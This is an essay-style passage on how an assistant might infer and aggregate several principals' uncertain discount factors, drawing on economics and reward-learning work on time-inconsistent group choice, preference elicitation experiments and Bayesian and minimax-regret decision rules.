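An observer can at least find out how much a conclusion depends on γ. Trying only the lowest and highest plausible values may not be enough, because Lau found that some predicted replacement rates rise and then fall as γ increases. He therefore had a computer search the whole range for the lowest and highest results, which took less than a minute per search. For discount factors between 0.7 and 0.95, the replacement cost stayed between 7.81 and 8.57, and the predicted chance of replacement at the highest mileage between 7.8 and 11.0 per cent.

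## Weighing principals whose discount factors are uncertain

When an assistant has several principals, whom it should help can depend on a discount factor that it can't identify. Suppose principal A is the person from the waiting example, whose record fits both γ = 0.9 with a later reward of x = 2 and γ = 0.5 with x = 6.48. The assistant can either give A this reward one period from now or give principal B a benefit worth 2 today. It weights its principals equally and picks the option that adds more to the sum of their discounted rewards. If γ is 0.9, A's reward is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so B should get the benefit. If γ is 0.5, A's reward is worth 0.5 × 6.48 = 3.24, so A should get the reward.

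Both explanations satisfy γ²x = 1.62, as does every other explanation in which waiting itself is neutral. The reward is therefore worth 1.62/γ one period ahead, and the assistant should favour A if γ is below 0.81 and B if it is above. The effect of the ambiguity depends on the delay:

| Delay before A's reward | Value if γ = 0.9 and x = 2 | Value if γ = 0.5 and x = 6.48 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 6.48 |
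| 1 | 1.80 | 3.24 |
| 2 | 1.62 | 1.62 |
| 3 | 1.46 | 0.81 |

When A's reward is two periods away, as in A's record, it has the same value under both discount factors, and B wins either way. At shorter delays, A's claim is stronger if A is impatient than if A is patient, because only a very large reward could have persuaded an impatient person to wait. At longer delays, this is reversed. If A's reward were three periods away and B's benefit were worth 1, the assistant should favour A at γ = 0.9 and B at γ = 0.5, the opposite of the earlier result.

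### Patience as extra weight

Errors in estimating γ matter most when it is close to 1. A benefit worth c in every period from now on has a discounted total of c/(1 − γ), which is 10c at γ = 0.9, 100c at 0.99 and 1,000c at 0.999. Suppose the assistant must choose between giving one principal this steady benefit and giving another a single benefit worth 500c today. It should choose the single benefit if the first principal's discount factor is 0.99, and the steady one if it is 0.999. At γ = 0.5, the same difference of 0.009 would change the steady benefit's total by less than 2 per cent.

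One could multiply each person's discounted total by 1 − γ, so that a steady benefit of c per period counts as c for everyone. Jackson and Yariv (2011) note in *Collective Dynamic Choice* that leaving this factor out gives patient people more weight. But including it gives them less weight when a benefit comes only once. A single benefit worth c today would count as 0.1c for someone with γ = 0.9 and 0.01c for someone with γ = 0.99. We cannot tell from people's choices which convention is fair, because choices don't determine the absolute size of a person's rewards.

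In a large group, a few very patient people can dominate an unadjusted sum. Dong, Tol and Wang (2025), in *The Weitzman premium on the social cost of carbon*, estimated the time preferences of 79,273 people in 76 countries and calculated the social cost of carbon for each person, which is the present value of the damage from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. The average of these figures was six times the figure for someone with average time preferences, and up to 200 times in some versions of the calculation. The people differed both in patience and in how readily they would shift consumption between periods.

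### Comparing one person's rewards with another's

The opening example also assumed that A's 1.8 and B's 2 were in the same units. But rewards inferred from choices are measured in units of each principal's own noise scale λ. If B's noise scale is twice A's on some common measure of welfare, B's benefit is worth 4 in A's units, and B should win whether A's claim is 1.8 or 3.24. We cannot infer the conversion rate from B's choices, because B would choose the same way if B cared strongly but chose carelessly as if B cared mildly but chose carefully.

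Economists often settle this by convention. *Social Discounting and Intergenerational Pareto* (Feng and Ke, 2018) assigns each person a value of 1 for one fixed outcome and 0 for another, which one can think of as the best and the worst. If A's later reward is the best thing A could get, it now counts as 1 whether x is 2 or 6.48. One period away, it is worth 0.9 if A is patient and 0.5 if A is impatient. Suppose B's benefit counts as 0.7. The assistant should then favour A if A is patient and B if A is impatient, which reverses the first answer. The assistant must therefore decide how to compare people before it can tell whether impatience strengthens or weakens A's claim.

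Another way to avoid needing common units is to multiply values instead of adding them. *Welfarist Control Design* (2026) suggests this for values in different periods that lack a common scale. If people's gains were multiplied, their units wouldn't matter, because doubling all of B's gains would double the product for every option and leave their ranking unchanged. But this method cannot settle the choice between A and B, because one of them gains nothing under each option, so both products are zero.

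### Why no fixed reward function can serve everyone

Even if the assistant knows every principal's rewards, discount factor and units, it cannot combine their preferences into an ordinary reward function if their discount factors differ. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) illustrates the problem with two objectives, work and play, which could equally belong to two principals.

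Each day the agent either works or plays. Playing gives 0.5 to the play objective, which has γ = 0.5, and working gives 0.3 to the work objective, which has γ = 0.9. Adding the two discounted totals gives these values:

| Plan | Combined value |
|---|---|
| Play every day | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 3.00 |
| Play today, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow on. But tomorrow the agent faces the same choice with the same rewards, so it again prefers to play for one day and then work. It ends up playing every day, which is the worst plan in the table.

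Pitis shows that this problem is general, starting from four conditions:

- *Expected utility.* Each principal, and the assistant acting for them, ranks uncertain prospects by the expected value of some function V.
- *Dynamic consistency.* If the assistant prefers one plan for tomorrow when it decides today, it still prefers that plan tomorrow. The same holds for each principal.
- *Pareto indifference.* If every principal is indifferent between two prospects, so is the assistant.
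- *Generality.* The method works for any combination of principals' preferences and ignores no one.

Expected utility and Pareto indifference together imply that the assistant's value function is a weighted sum of the principals' value functions, plus a constant (Harsanyi's theorem, 1955). The weights wᵢ are the same in every state. Expected utility and dynamic consistency imply that the assistant's values also satisfy a Bellman equation with its own discount factor, γ_Σ.

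These two requirements conflict. If two possible futures, starting next period, differ in value by D for principal 1 and do not differ for principal 2, the weighted sum of the principals' values today differs by w₁γ₁D. The assistant's own Bellman equation gives a difference of γ_Σw₁D, so γ_Σ must equal γ₁. If the futures differ only for principal 2, the same argument gives γ_Σ = γ₂. Both can be true only if the principals have the same discount factor. Pitis constructs the required futures by mixing policies at random, which takes at least three policies, none of them a mixture of the other two.

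A reward is *Markovian* if it depends only on the current state and action, as all the rewards in the decision model do. The theorem means that no Markovian reward can represent principals with different discount factors while meeting all four conditions. In the example, the best plan requires the agent to remember whether it has already played.

### Weights that change over time

Pitis solves this by letting the weights depend on what has happened so far. After each period, the assistant multiplies principal i's weight by γᵢ. If both objectives start with a weight of 1, then after one day the play objective has a weight of 0.5 and the work objective 0.9. Playing once more before working is now worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 2.7 = 2.68, while working from now on is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, so the agent keeps to its plan.

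The assistant can store one extra number for each objective, the product of γᵢ/γ_Σ over all periods so far, instead of the whole history. It multiplies the objective's starting weight by this number. With these numbers in the state, the combined reward is Markovian again.

The more patient principals steadily gain influence under this rule. If two principals have discount factors of 0.99 and 0.9, the patient one's relative weight grows by 10 per cent per period, because 0.99/0.9 = 1.1. It doubles in just over seven periods and is 117 times its original size after 50. Heal and Millner, in *Discounting Under Disagreement*, similarly find that when a planner divides a shared resource efficiently, the group behaves in the long run as if it had the time preference of its most patient member.

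Behaviour supplies only some of what the scheme needs:

| Input | What behaviour reveals |
|---|---|
| Environment T | The true probabilities, by counting what follows each action |
| Each principal's discount factor γᵢ | Nothing from one record with unrestricted rewards |
| How much better one plan is than another for each principal | The difference in units of that principal's λ, once γᵢ and T are known |
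| Starting weights wᵢ | Nothing |
| The assistant's discount factor γ_Σ | Nothing |

Potential shaping, the ambiguity that remains when γᵢ is known, is harmless here because it never changes which plan is best. The starting weights have to convert between the principals' units as well as express how much each person should count. Pitis extends the results to soft-optimal choosers by defining their utility as an arbitrary constant k times a logarithm, which still leaves the conversion between units undetermined.

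Pitis describes the choice of γ_Σ as a normative question and leaves it open. One option is to use the highest individual discount factor. In the basic scheme, the choice doesn't affect behaviour because γ_Σ rescales everyone's weight equally. The scheme assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities. If they don't, Pitis suggests using the assistant's own probabilities for everyone, which replaces people's actual preferences with idealised ones.

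Errors in γᵢ compound over time. Suppose the less patient principal in the earlier pair has γ = 0.95, but the assistant assumes 0.9. After 20 periods, the more patient principal's relative weight should be 2.3 times its original size, but the assistant would make it 6.7 times its original size.

*Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the discount factors determine when to act. Alice and Bob own a hotel that earns each of them $3 million a year. In the year they expand it, each loses $1 million instead, and from then on each earns $6 million a year. Alice has a discount factor of 2/3 and would expand at once. Bob's is 1/3, and he would never expand. Compared with never expanding, expanding after k years gains Alice 2 × (2/3)ᵏ and costs Bob 2.5 × (1/3)ᵏ, in millions. The total is highest at k = 2, so an agent that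 maximises it waits two years. If Bob's discount factor were 1/2, his loss would be only (1/2)ᵏ and the agent should expand immediately.

Bahmani and colleagues prove that, in general, the best strategy eventually follows the most patient principal and uses the others' preferences only to break ties. The timing of the switch depends on the ratio of the discount factors. Suppose that departing from the patient principal's plan today would lower that principal's payoff by 1 and raise another's by 10. If the patient principal's discount factor is 0.99 and the other's is 0.9, such a departure is worthwhile for about 24 periods. If the other's is 0.95, it is worthwhile for about 56. The switch can take far longer when the discount factors are nearly equal. In one example from Bahmani and colleagues, with discount factors of about 0.526 and 0.524, it takes 762 periods.

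Pitis is uneasy about letting the weights chosen on the first day govern all later decisions, because preferences change. A compromise, which Pitis calls *historical discounting*, mixes some of the principals' current starting weights back in each period. Pitis tests this on a version of the example in which the agent gradually comes to prefer occasional play to daily play. Under the original scheme, it plays once and then works forever. When the current starting weights make up 5 per cent of the mixture, it plays once, works for 23 days and then plays every tenth day. This schedule loses only about 1 per cent of the value, as judged by the standards of the first day.

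### Must group decisions be inconsistent?

Jackson and Yariv reached a related result in economics. In their example, Constantine (γ = 0.5) and Patience (γ = 0.8) share a household, enjoy everything equally and maximise the sum of their utilities. Offered 10 units of utility each today or 15 each tomorrow, they compare 20 with 15 × (0.5 + 0.8) = 19.5 and take the 10 today. If both options are a day later, they compare 10 × (0.5 + 0.8) = 13 with 15 × (0.25 + 0.64) = 13.35 and choose to wait. The household therefore has present bias even though neither person does.

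Impatient people's weights shrink faster, so patient people decide more of the comparison as the options move further into the future. If discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the group's weight on a reward t periods away is exactly 1/(1 + t), which is hyperbolic discounting with k = 1. An observer who saw only the group's choices could easily mistake the group for a single person with present bias.

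An assistant that averages over its own uncertainty about γ can create the same bias. *Aggregating time preferences with decreasing impatience* (2016) makes this point about any decision maker unsure which discount function applies. Suppose the rewards are known and a single principal's γ is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.5. The average weight on a reward then falls by 30 per cent over the first period of delay but by only 24 per cent over the next.

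If we try to avoid this by giving the whole group the average discount factor, the group may reject a change that all its members want. Jackson and Yariv give an example with two people whose discount factors are 0 and 1, extreme values chosen for simple arithmetic. Suppose a change adds 1 to this period's utility, takes 6 from the next period's and adds 6 to the one after. Both people gain 1, but at the average discount factor of 0.5 the change is worth 1 − 3 + 1.5 = −0.5, so the group would reject it.

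Their general theorem is that if everyone has a different discount factor, a method that respects unanimous preferences and is time consistent must follow a single person's preferences. In their laboratory experiments, subjects chose on behalf of people with different assigned discount factors. Three quarters of the subjects showed present bias, and fewer than 2 per cent were time consistent.

Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, object that Jackson and Yariv's definition of time consistency asks for too much. They distinguish three properties:

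- *Time consistency* means that a plan preferred today is still preferred when the time comes.
- *Time invariance* means that the group ranks possible futures in the same way at every date.
- *Stationarity* means that, judged from a single date, delaying two options equally never reverses their ranking.

Any two of these imply the third. Jackson and Yariv's definition combines time invariance with stationarity. A group that takes account of people with different discount factors cannot be stationary, so it must give up time invariance or time consistency. If it gives up time invariance, it can stay time consistent by weighting each person in proportion to wᵢγᵢᵗ at date t, which is Pitis's rule. After one day, Constantine's weight is 0.5 and Patience's is 0.8, so they again compare 13 with 13.35 and wait as planned. *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*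 (Ma, 2023), a correction to Millner and Heal's study, shows that other weights can also work if some people share a discount factor.

Millner and Heal make a similar criticism of the experiments. The subjects made only one-off choices, so nobody could abandon a plan. The results are strong evidence against stationarity but provide little evidence about time consistency. Millner and Heal also reinterpret Adams and colleagues' 2014 study of household purchases. The study rejected a single discount factor for the whole household but found considerable support for weights that change over time in this way.

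*On the time consistency of collective preferences* (2016) questions different premises, noting that Jackson and Yariv assume constant weights and a common stream of consumption that the group does not choose. An assistant that gives different things to different principals doesn't meet the common-consumption assumption, but Feng and Ke cite a similar impossibility result by Zuber (2011) for private consumption.

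*Monotone additive statistics* (2021) instead drops the assumption that the group maximises expected discounted utility. For a reward that arrives at an uncertain date, it takes the certain delay that each person would find equally good and averages these delays across the group. For example, if a reward is equally likely to arrive now or in ten periods, someone with γ = 0.9 finds this as good as a certain delay of 3.7 periods, and someone with γ = 0.5 as good as a delay of one period, so the average is about 2.4. Postponing everything by one period adds exactly one period to each person's equivalent delay, so it never reverses the group's ranking. The method still requires everyone's discount factor.

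### Should an assistant adopt its principals' discounting?

Millner and Heal defend holding people to their own time preferences when the same people are present throughout. They imagine twins, impatient Ada and patient Bertha, who inherit a fortune at sixty and get half each. Ten years later, Ada has spent much more of her share than Bertha has of hers. A planner who gave the twins equal weights at every date would now take some of Bertha's savings and give them to Ada. Millner and Heal expect most people to find this unfair, and conclude that the weights should depend on the time since the inheritance. They think time invariance describes decisions between generations better, because each new generation makes its own choices.

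The same rule looks harsher when a person is extremely impatient. Hayashi and Lombardi (2020), in *Social discount rate*, consider someone who cares only about the first day. If the weights follow each person's discounting, this person gets a share on that day and nothing afterward. Hayashi and Lombardi doubt that a planner could stick to this allocation, and argue that people are not fully responsible for their impatience, since upbringing and social circumstances affect it.

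They therefore propose a common discount factor. Society has to endorse a plan only if every member is better off under it, whichever member's discount factor is used to judge the plan. They prove that the common discount factor must then be one that some member has. If the method for choosing it also treats everyone alike and responds smoothly to changes in people's preferences, it must be a generalised median, a class of rules that includes choosing the lowest, the middle or the highest value.

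Feng and Ke also support a common discount factor, but for policies that affect several generations. They require society to accept a policy if everyone in every generation prefers it. If the horizon is long enough and people's tastes vary enough, the common discount factor must then be higher than the most patient person's long-run discount factor. In *Inequality and Social Discounting*, Farhi and Werning (2007) also value future generations directly. Feng and Ke contrast such views with those of Eckstein, Bain and Marglin, who held that public decisions should reflect only the preferences of people alive now. These arguments concern people who are not yet born, so they apply less clearly to an assistant whose principals are all alive. However, Hayashi and Lombardi read Feng and Ke's generations as one person's present and future selves, in which case the dispute would arise within a single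 principal's life.

Andrew Caplin and John Leahy hold a view of this kind in *The social discount rate* (2004). In their model, people may later regret how much they spent when younger. Policymakers should then be more patient than citizens, because citizens' choices favour the present too heavily. On this view, an assistant should treat some of a principal's impatience as a mistake.

Millner and Heal point out that a person who cares only about the future makes the same choices as one who also values past enjoyment, because nobody can change the past. The assistant therefore cannot tell the two apart from their choices, even though the difference affects how much it owes to someone who has already had their share.

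An assistant that applies a common discount factor to everyone still has to learn each principal's own. If it uses γ = 0.95, A's reward two periods away is worth 1.81 if x = 2 and 5.85 if x = 6.48. B's benefit is worth 2, so the decision now depends on which explanation is right. It didn't when the assistant used A's own discount factor, because the uncertainty about γ and the uncertainty about x cancelled at this delay. With a common factor they no longer cancel, because the assistant still needs A's true γ to infer x.

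An assistant that corrects for impatience also has to know how much of an apparent discount factor is due to impatience. The person in the survival-risk example seemed to have γ = 0.9 mainly because they expected a 9.1 per cent risk in each period. If that risk is real and the assistant treats the discounting as impatience, giving up benefits today for rewards ten periods away, those rewards will arrive only about 39 per cent of the time.

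## Asking better questions and acting under remaining uncertainty

An assistant that cannot learn a principal's discount factor by watching can ask questions instead. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* notes that standard experiments on time preference vary what people will get later while holding fixed what they get now. The experimenter therefore creates the exclusion restriction that is hard to find in everyday behaviour.

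Most of these experiments offer money, which brings back part of the original problem, because the inferred discount factor depends on how much the person values each amount. Suppose a person finds $50 now and $100 in a year equally good. If they value $100 twice as much as $50, their annual discount factor is 0.5. But a second $50 usually adds less value than the first. If value grows with the square root of the amount, $100 is worth only 1.41 times as much to them as $50, and their discount factor is 0.71.

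### Making the reward cancel

Amin and Singh designed an experiment in which the discount factor cancels and the answers reveal only rewards. Attema, Bleichrodt and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring Discounting without Measuring Utility*, do the reverse by offering the same weekly payment during one of two stretches of time and looking for the point at which a person finds both equally good.

Suppose a person is indifferent between a payment in each of weeks 1 to 20 and the same payment in each of weeks 21 to 52. Let u be the worth of the payment and dⱼ the weight the person gives to week j. Then

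u(d₁ + … + d₂₀) = u(d₂₁ + … + d₅₂)

and u cancels. The first 20 weeks therefore carry half of the year's total weight. With exponential discounting, this one answer gives a weekly discount factor of about 0.982. The noise scale doesn't matter either, because a soft-optimal chooser who is indifferent picks each option half the time whatever λ is.

The next question splits weeks 1 to 20 in the same way, which gives the point where a quarter of the weight has passed. Another splits weeks 21 to 52. Repeating this traces the person's whole pattern of discounting without assuming any formula for it.

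Attema and colleagues tried the method on 104 students in Rotterdam and excluded seven who gave erratic answers. Five questions measured discounting. Each was a list of choices in which one option gradually improved, and the row where the student switched showed the point of indifference. One student in each of the five sessions received real payments for one of their choices. The average discount rate was 35 per cent a year.

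A conventional method gave the same average. It needed seven questions about delay, plus 20 about risky prospects to work out how much each student valued different sums. But the two methods' measures of a student's impatience had a correlation of only about 0.25. For an assistant, this weak correlation matters more than the matching averages, because the assistant needs to know how patient one particular person is.

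The direct method assumes that how much a payment in one week is worth to a person does not depend on what they receive in other weeks. Attema and colleagues included two tests of this assumption. The students' answers violated it in one test, but mostly by a small amount, with 80 of the 97 students within a week of the predicted answer. Their answers in the other test showed no detectable violation. The assumption is less plausible for restaurant meals, since someone who has eaten out every night for a month may not enjoy the next dinner much.

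None of the payments was immediate, so the experiment could not detect present bias. Exponential discounting fitted the answers best, but that is little evidence of how the students would have treated immediate payments.

### Varying future prices

Marketing researchers have used hypothetical purchases to separate rewards from discounting. In two surveys about Blu-ray players, they showed respondents experts' price forecasts for several periods and asked whether and when they would buy. The researchers could change a later price without changing today's, and they didn't have to guess what prices respondents expected because they told them which prices to expect.

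For example, suppose a price cut today raises the log odds of buying today rather than never by 1, and the same cut next year raises the log odds of buying next year rather than never by 0.7. If the saving, once it arrives, matters equally to the buyer in either year, γ is 0.7. The player's worth cancels because it is the same before and after each cut.

The average discount rate in the surveys was 43 per cent, or a discount factor of about 0.70. Rates varied widely between people, but there was little evidence of hyperbolic discounting. Respondents didn't have to buy anything, so the estimates depend on their having predicted their own behaviour correctly.

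### How many choices are enough?

In the waiting example, A's record fits both γ = 0.9 with a later reward of 2 and γ = 0.5 with a later reward of 6.48. Suppose the assistant now offers the same later reward one period away instead of two, and waiting is still neutral. A then waits 69 per cent of the time if γ is 0.9 (log odds of 0.80) and 90 per cent of the time if γ is 0.5 (log odds of 2.24).

Each time A waits, the evidence shifts towards γ = 0.5 by a factor of 1.31, and each time A takes the early reward, it shifts towards γ = 0.9 by a factor of 3.22. If γ is 0.9, the natural logarithm of the evidence for 0.9 grows by an average of 0.177 per choice, so reaching 20 to 1, a logarithm of 3.0, takes about 17 choices. If γ is 0.5, reaching 20 to 1 in favour of 0.5 takes about 23.

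Changing the delay changes the number of choices considerably:

| Delay before the later reward | Waits if γ = 0.9 | Waits if γ = 0.5 | Choices to separate 0.9 from 0.5 | Choices to separate 0.9 from 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 99.6% | 3 to 10 | about 550 |
| One period | 69% | 90% | 17 to 23 | about 2,500 |
| Two periods | 65% | 65% | no number is enough | no number is enough |
| Three periods | 61% | 45% | about 58 | about 3,800 |

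The best question is which reward A would choose if both were available now. The answer measures the later reward directly, and γ then follows from the old record. But an assistant can't always ask this question, because some rewards, such as a concert in five months, can't be made available now. The answer is also misleading if A likes or dislikes waiting in itself, since only the choices in the old record involved waiting.

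These figures are averages. If γ is 0.9, the assistant has only a 44 per cent chance of getting evidence of 20 to 1 from 17 one-period choices, and it needs about 35 choices to raise that chance to 80 per cent. The calculation also assumes that the assistant knows the 65 per cent figure exactly and has only two explanations to compare.

With more possibilities to consider, the assistant can use each answer to choose the next question. *Step-DAD* (2025) tests this on simulated people who answer 20 questions of the form "Would you prefer R now or $100 in D days?" It scores each method by how much the answers should reduce uncertainty about the person. The scale is logarithmic, so each extra point means a further reduction by a factor of about 2.7. Random questions scored 2.2, and a fixed questionnaire from psychology did worse, at 1.9. A set of questions optimised in advance scored 2.5, and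 an earlier adaptive method scored 4.5. The new method, which retrains its question-choosing rule halfway through, scored 6.7.

*TestBED* (2026), a toolkit for designing experiments, includes the same problem and treats both the discount rate and the amount of noise as unknown. In both cases, the simulated people follow the model used to choose the questions. Real people may not, and if the model is wrong, a method that concentrates on the questions that are most informative under that model may never select the one that would reveal the error.

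The time people take to answer also provides evidence about their preferences. People tend to decide slowly when they value two options almost equally, so a slow answer suggests a weak preference. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) compared estimates for 100 people with and without response times. Including response times raised the estimated discount factor for almost 90 per cent of them. The study concludes that estimates from choices alone slightly understate patience, although an error in its model of how people deliberate could also produce a consistent gap.

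The most informative kind of evidence also depends on how much the assistant can collect. When Larian and colleagues allowed only five queries, demonstrations narrowed the possible rewards more than comparisons between two courses of action, the reverse of their result for unlimited data. Their algorithm first picks the environments that reveal the most about the reward, then looks for questions within them that take little effort. It assumes γ is known, so an assistant would have to extend the algorithm to learn the discount factor too.

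### Money, welfare and honest answers

Even a precise answer about money may not show how a person discounts their own welfare, because it may reflect the interest rate they can borrow at or a shortage of cash. Someone who can borrow at 5 per cent should prefer $110 in a year to $100 today however impatient they are, because they can borrow $100 now, repay $105 from the $110, and keep $5. Someone who can't pay this month's rent may take the $100 today even if they are very patient.

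An assistant could ask about the things it will have to decide on, such as meals, free evenings or months of good health. The direct method suits some of these, and Attema and colleagues adapted it from earlier work on health. They warn that if people discount large and small sums differently, the results hold only for sums close to those in the questions.

A principal may also answer dishonestly if the answers affect how much they get. If the assistant adds up discounted rewards, A gains from seeming impatient when competing with B for a benefit one period away, because A's claim is then worth 3.24 instead of 1.8. If the assistant instead gives everyone's best outcome a value of 1, A gains from seeming patient.

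Attema and colleagues considered whether people could manipulate a method in which earlier answers determine later questions. They dismissed the risk in their experiment because the students could hardly have noticed the link or worked out how to exploit it. People who deal with an assistant every day, and know that it is weighing their interests against someone else's, have more opportunity to learn how their answers affect what it does.

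A loses nothing by lying when the questions are hypothetical, but gives up substantial reward when the choices are real. Suppose that γ is 0.9 and A imitates someone with γ = 0.5, waiting on 90 per cent of one-period offers instead of 69 per cent. A loses least by waiting whenever A's preference for the early reward is weak. The loss still averages 0.13 per choice, or 3.0 over the 23 choices needed for evidence of 20 to 1.

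In the soft-optimal model, A gives up λ log 20 in value to produce false evidence of 20 to 1, whatever the question. Cheating therefore benefits A if it wins two rewards worth 1.8 each, but not if it wins only one. More informative questions let A produce the same false evidence in fewer choices, without increasing A's loss.

### Averaging over explanations

If the assistant has to decide before it can separate the explanations, it can give each one a probability and choose the option with the highest expected value. In the choice between A and B, A's benefit is worth 1.8 if γ is 0.9 and 3.24 if γ is 0.5, and B's is worth 2. If the two explanations are equally likely, A's benefit has an expected value of 2.52, so A should get the benefit. B should get it only if the probability that γ is 0.9 is above 86 per cent.

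More of the same data cannot correct these probabilities. Both explanations predict the same choices at a delay of two periods, so an assistant that starts by giving one of them a probability of 50 or 90 per cent will still give it that probability after observing a million such choices. *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models* (Poirier, 1998) describes this limitation of Bayesian analysis, which always gives an answer in such cases even though the data provide no information about some quantities.

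The probability of a discount factor can change even when the data cannot test it, which can make the lack of evidence hard to spot. Suppose the assistant starts with a 90 per cent probability that γ is 0.9 and a 10 per cent probability that it is 0.5, and regards every later reward x between 0 and 10 as equally likely. It then learns from the record that γ²x is close to 1.62. A wider range of x is compatible with this at γ = 0.5, where a change in x has less effect on behaviour, so the probability of 0.5 rises to 26 per cent. The expected value of A's benefit is now 2.18, so the assistant favours A.

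If the assistant had instead treated every doubling of x as equally likely, the probability assigned to 0.5 would have stayed at 10 per cent. A's benefit would have been worth 1.94, and the assistant would have chosen B. The decision depends on a technical assumption about rewards that cannot be tested against the record.

Gustafson's *Concluding Thoughts* gives the general rule that data do not change the distribution of an unidentified quantity given the identified ones, but can change its overall distribution by updating the identified ones. Here the record identifies γ²x, so the probabilities stop changing once γ²x is known precisely.

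Bayesian intervals can also be narrower than the data justify. If the assistant's final belief is spread evenly over discount factors from 0.5 to 0.9, its central 90 per cent interval runs from 0.52 to 0.88, though the record fits 0.51 and 0.89 just as well. Moon and Schorfheide (2012), in *Bayesian and Frequentist Inference in Partially Identified Models*, show that with large samples, such intervals exclude parts of the estimated identified set. They recommend reporting the identified set and the prior alongside the interval, so that readers can see which part of the answer came from the data.

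As a compromise, *Estimation Under Ambiguity* proposes considering a range of priors around a benchmark and choosing the option that does best under the least favourable one. If the assistant allows any probability from 30 to 70 per cent for γ = 0.9, A's benefit is worth at least 2.23. A is therefore the better option throughout the range, and the assistant doesn't need to settle on a single prior.

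### Preparing for the worst case

An assistant can also make decisions without assigning probabilities to possible rewards. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, start from the set of all rewards that fit the evidence. They calculate the largest loss each decision could produce under any reward in the set, then choose the decision with the smallest worst-case loss. Most existing methods instead pick one reward that fits and act as if it were correct.

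Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm, Rob-ReL, estimates how much more a person values one policy than another. It finds the smallest and largest differences in value that fit the evidence and reports the midpoint of that range, because no other estimate has a smaller worst-case error. It can combine demonstrations with comparisons between policies or between single courses of action. They prove that the amount of data it needs grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. With more data of the same kind, however, the error bound approaches half the width of the range rather than zero.

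They illustrate this with a simulated person, Alice, who travels along a three-lane road and likes some of the objects on it more than others. The task is to estimate how much she prefers always steering right to always steering left. The true difference is 0.39. Six pieces of feedback narrow it to between −0.62 and 1.02, so Rob-ReL reports the midpoint, 0.20, and guarantees an error of at most 0.82. An arbitrary reward that fits the feedback could have given an error of up to 1.64. The guarantee is still weak, since the range includes both negative and positive values and so doesn't establish which policy Alice prefers.

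For the choice between A and B, the word "worst" can mean two things. The assistant can look at the lowest value each option might have, or at its largest possible *regret*, which is how much better the other option might turn out to be:

| Who gets the benefit | Value if γ = 0.9 | Value if γ = 0.5 | Lowest value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.80 | 3.24 | 1.80 | 0.20 |
| B | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.24 |

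B has the better worst case, because its benefit is certain to be worth 2. But A has the smaller worst-case regret, at most 0.20 compared with up to 1.24 for B. Lazzati and Metelli measure the loss from a plan by how far it falls short of the best one, so their approach would favour A. Considering only the lowest value ignores how much A might gain, which seems a poor way to treat someone whose preferences are merely unclear.

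The weakness of regret is that it depends heavily on the most extreme explanation the assistant takes seriously. The record fits every discount factor γ above zero, and A's benefit is worth 1.62/γ, so choosing B could in principle cause unlimited regret. If the assistant is sure that γ is at least 0.68, the answer changes to B. Choosing that lower bound is as much a judgement as choosing a prior.

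The two rules also give A opposite incentives. If the assistant uses the lowest value, an impatient A has a reason to answer questions, because the answers would raise that value from 1.80 to 3.24. Under the regret rule, a patient A does better by not answering, because the possibility of a much larger claim is enough for A to win.

The assistant could reduce the largest expected regret further, from 0.20 to 0.17, by randomising and choosing A with a probability of 86 per cent. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2023) shows that, in a class of problems with a wide enough identified set, infinitely many rules share the smallest worst regret, and some of them behave very differently. Minimising the worst regret may therefore not be enough to determine what the assistant should do.

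Sampling error adds to the uncertainty, because the assistant knows A's 65 per cent only from a finite record. Christensen, Moon and Schorfheide (2022), in *Optimal Decision Rules when Payoffs are Partially Identified*, take the worst case over what the data cannot identify and average over the sampling uncertainty in what the data can identify. If the 65 per cent came from 50 choices, their approach would raise A's regret from 0.20 to about 0.25 and leave B's at 1.24, so A would still have the lower regret.

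In closer cases the averaging can change the decision. Christensen and colleagues used evidence from 14 randomised trials to decide whether to offer job training to young people in Germany. For some groups, their rule gave a different recommendation from one that treated the estimates as exact.

### When to ask

A question is worth asking only if some answer would change the decision. Suppose the assistant thinks γ = 0.9 and γ = 0.5 are equally likely, and so favours A. Learning the true discount factor would help only if it were 0.9, in which case switching to B would gain 0.20. Perfect information is therefore worth 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.10. If the time and annoyance of each one-period question reduce the payoff by 0.01, the 20 or so questions needed for strong evidence would reduce it by about 0.20, twice the most they could be expected to gain.

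Asking one such question has no value in this case because neither answer would change the assistant's choice. If A takes the early reward, the probability that γ is 0.9 rises from 50 to 76 per cent, still below the 86 per cent at which the assistant would switch to B. Two early choices would raise it to 91 per cent, so asking two questions has some value, though only about 0.004.

*Active Inference with People* (2026) describes a way to choose questions by weighing the information they should provide against drawbacks such as the time they take. This would stop an assistant from asking endless questions, but information about γ is not always useful. Separating 0.9 from 0.85 takes about 2,500 one-period choices, and B should get the benefit whether A's claim is worth 1.80 or 1.91. If A's reward were two periods away, even a perfect measurement of γ would make no difference.

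The case for asking is stronger when the same discount factor matters to many decisions. Over 100 choices like the one between A and B, perfect information would be worth 10 instead of 0.10, while the burden of asking would stay the same. The case is stronger still if the assistant can ask about both rewards without a delay, because three to ten choices may then be enough. An assistant that prefers guarantees to probabilities can apply a similar test using Lazzati and Metelli's worst-case loss. It can act if that loss is small enough to accept, and should otherwise collect more feedback, provided that the feedback could reduce the loss.
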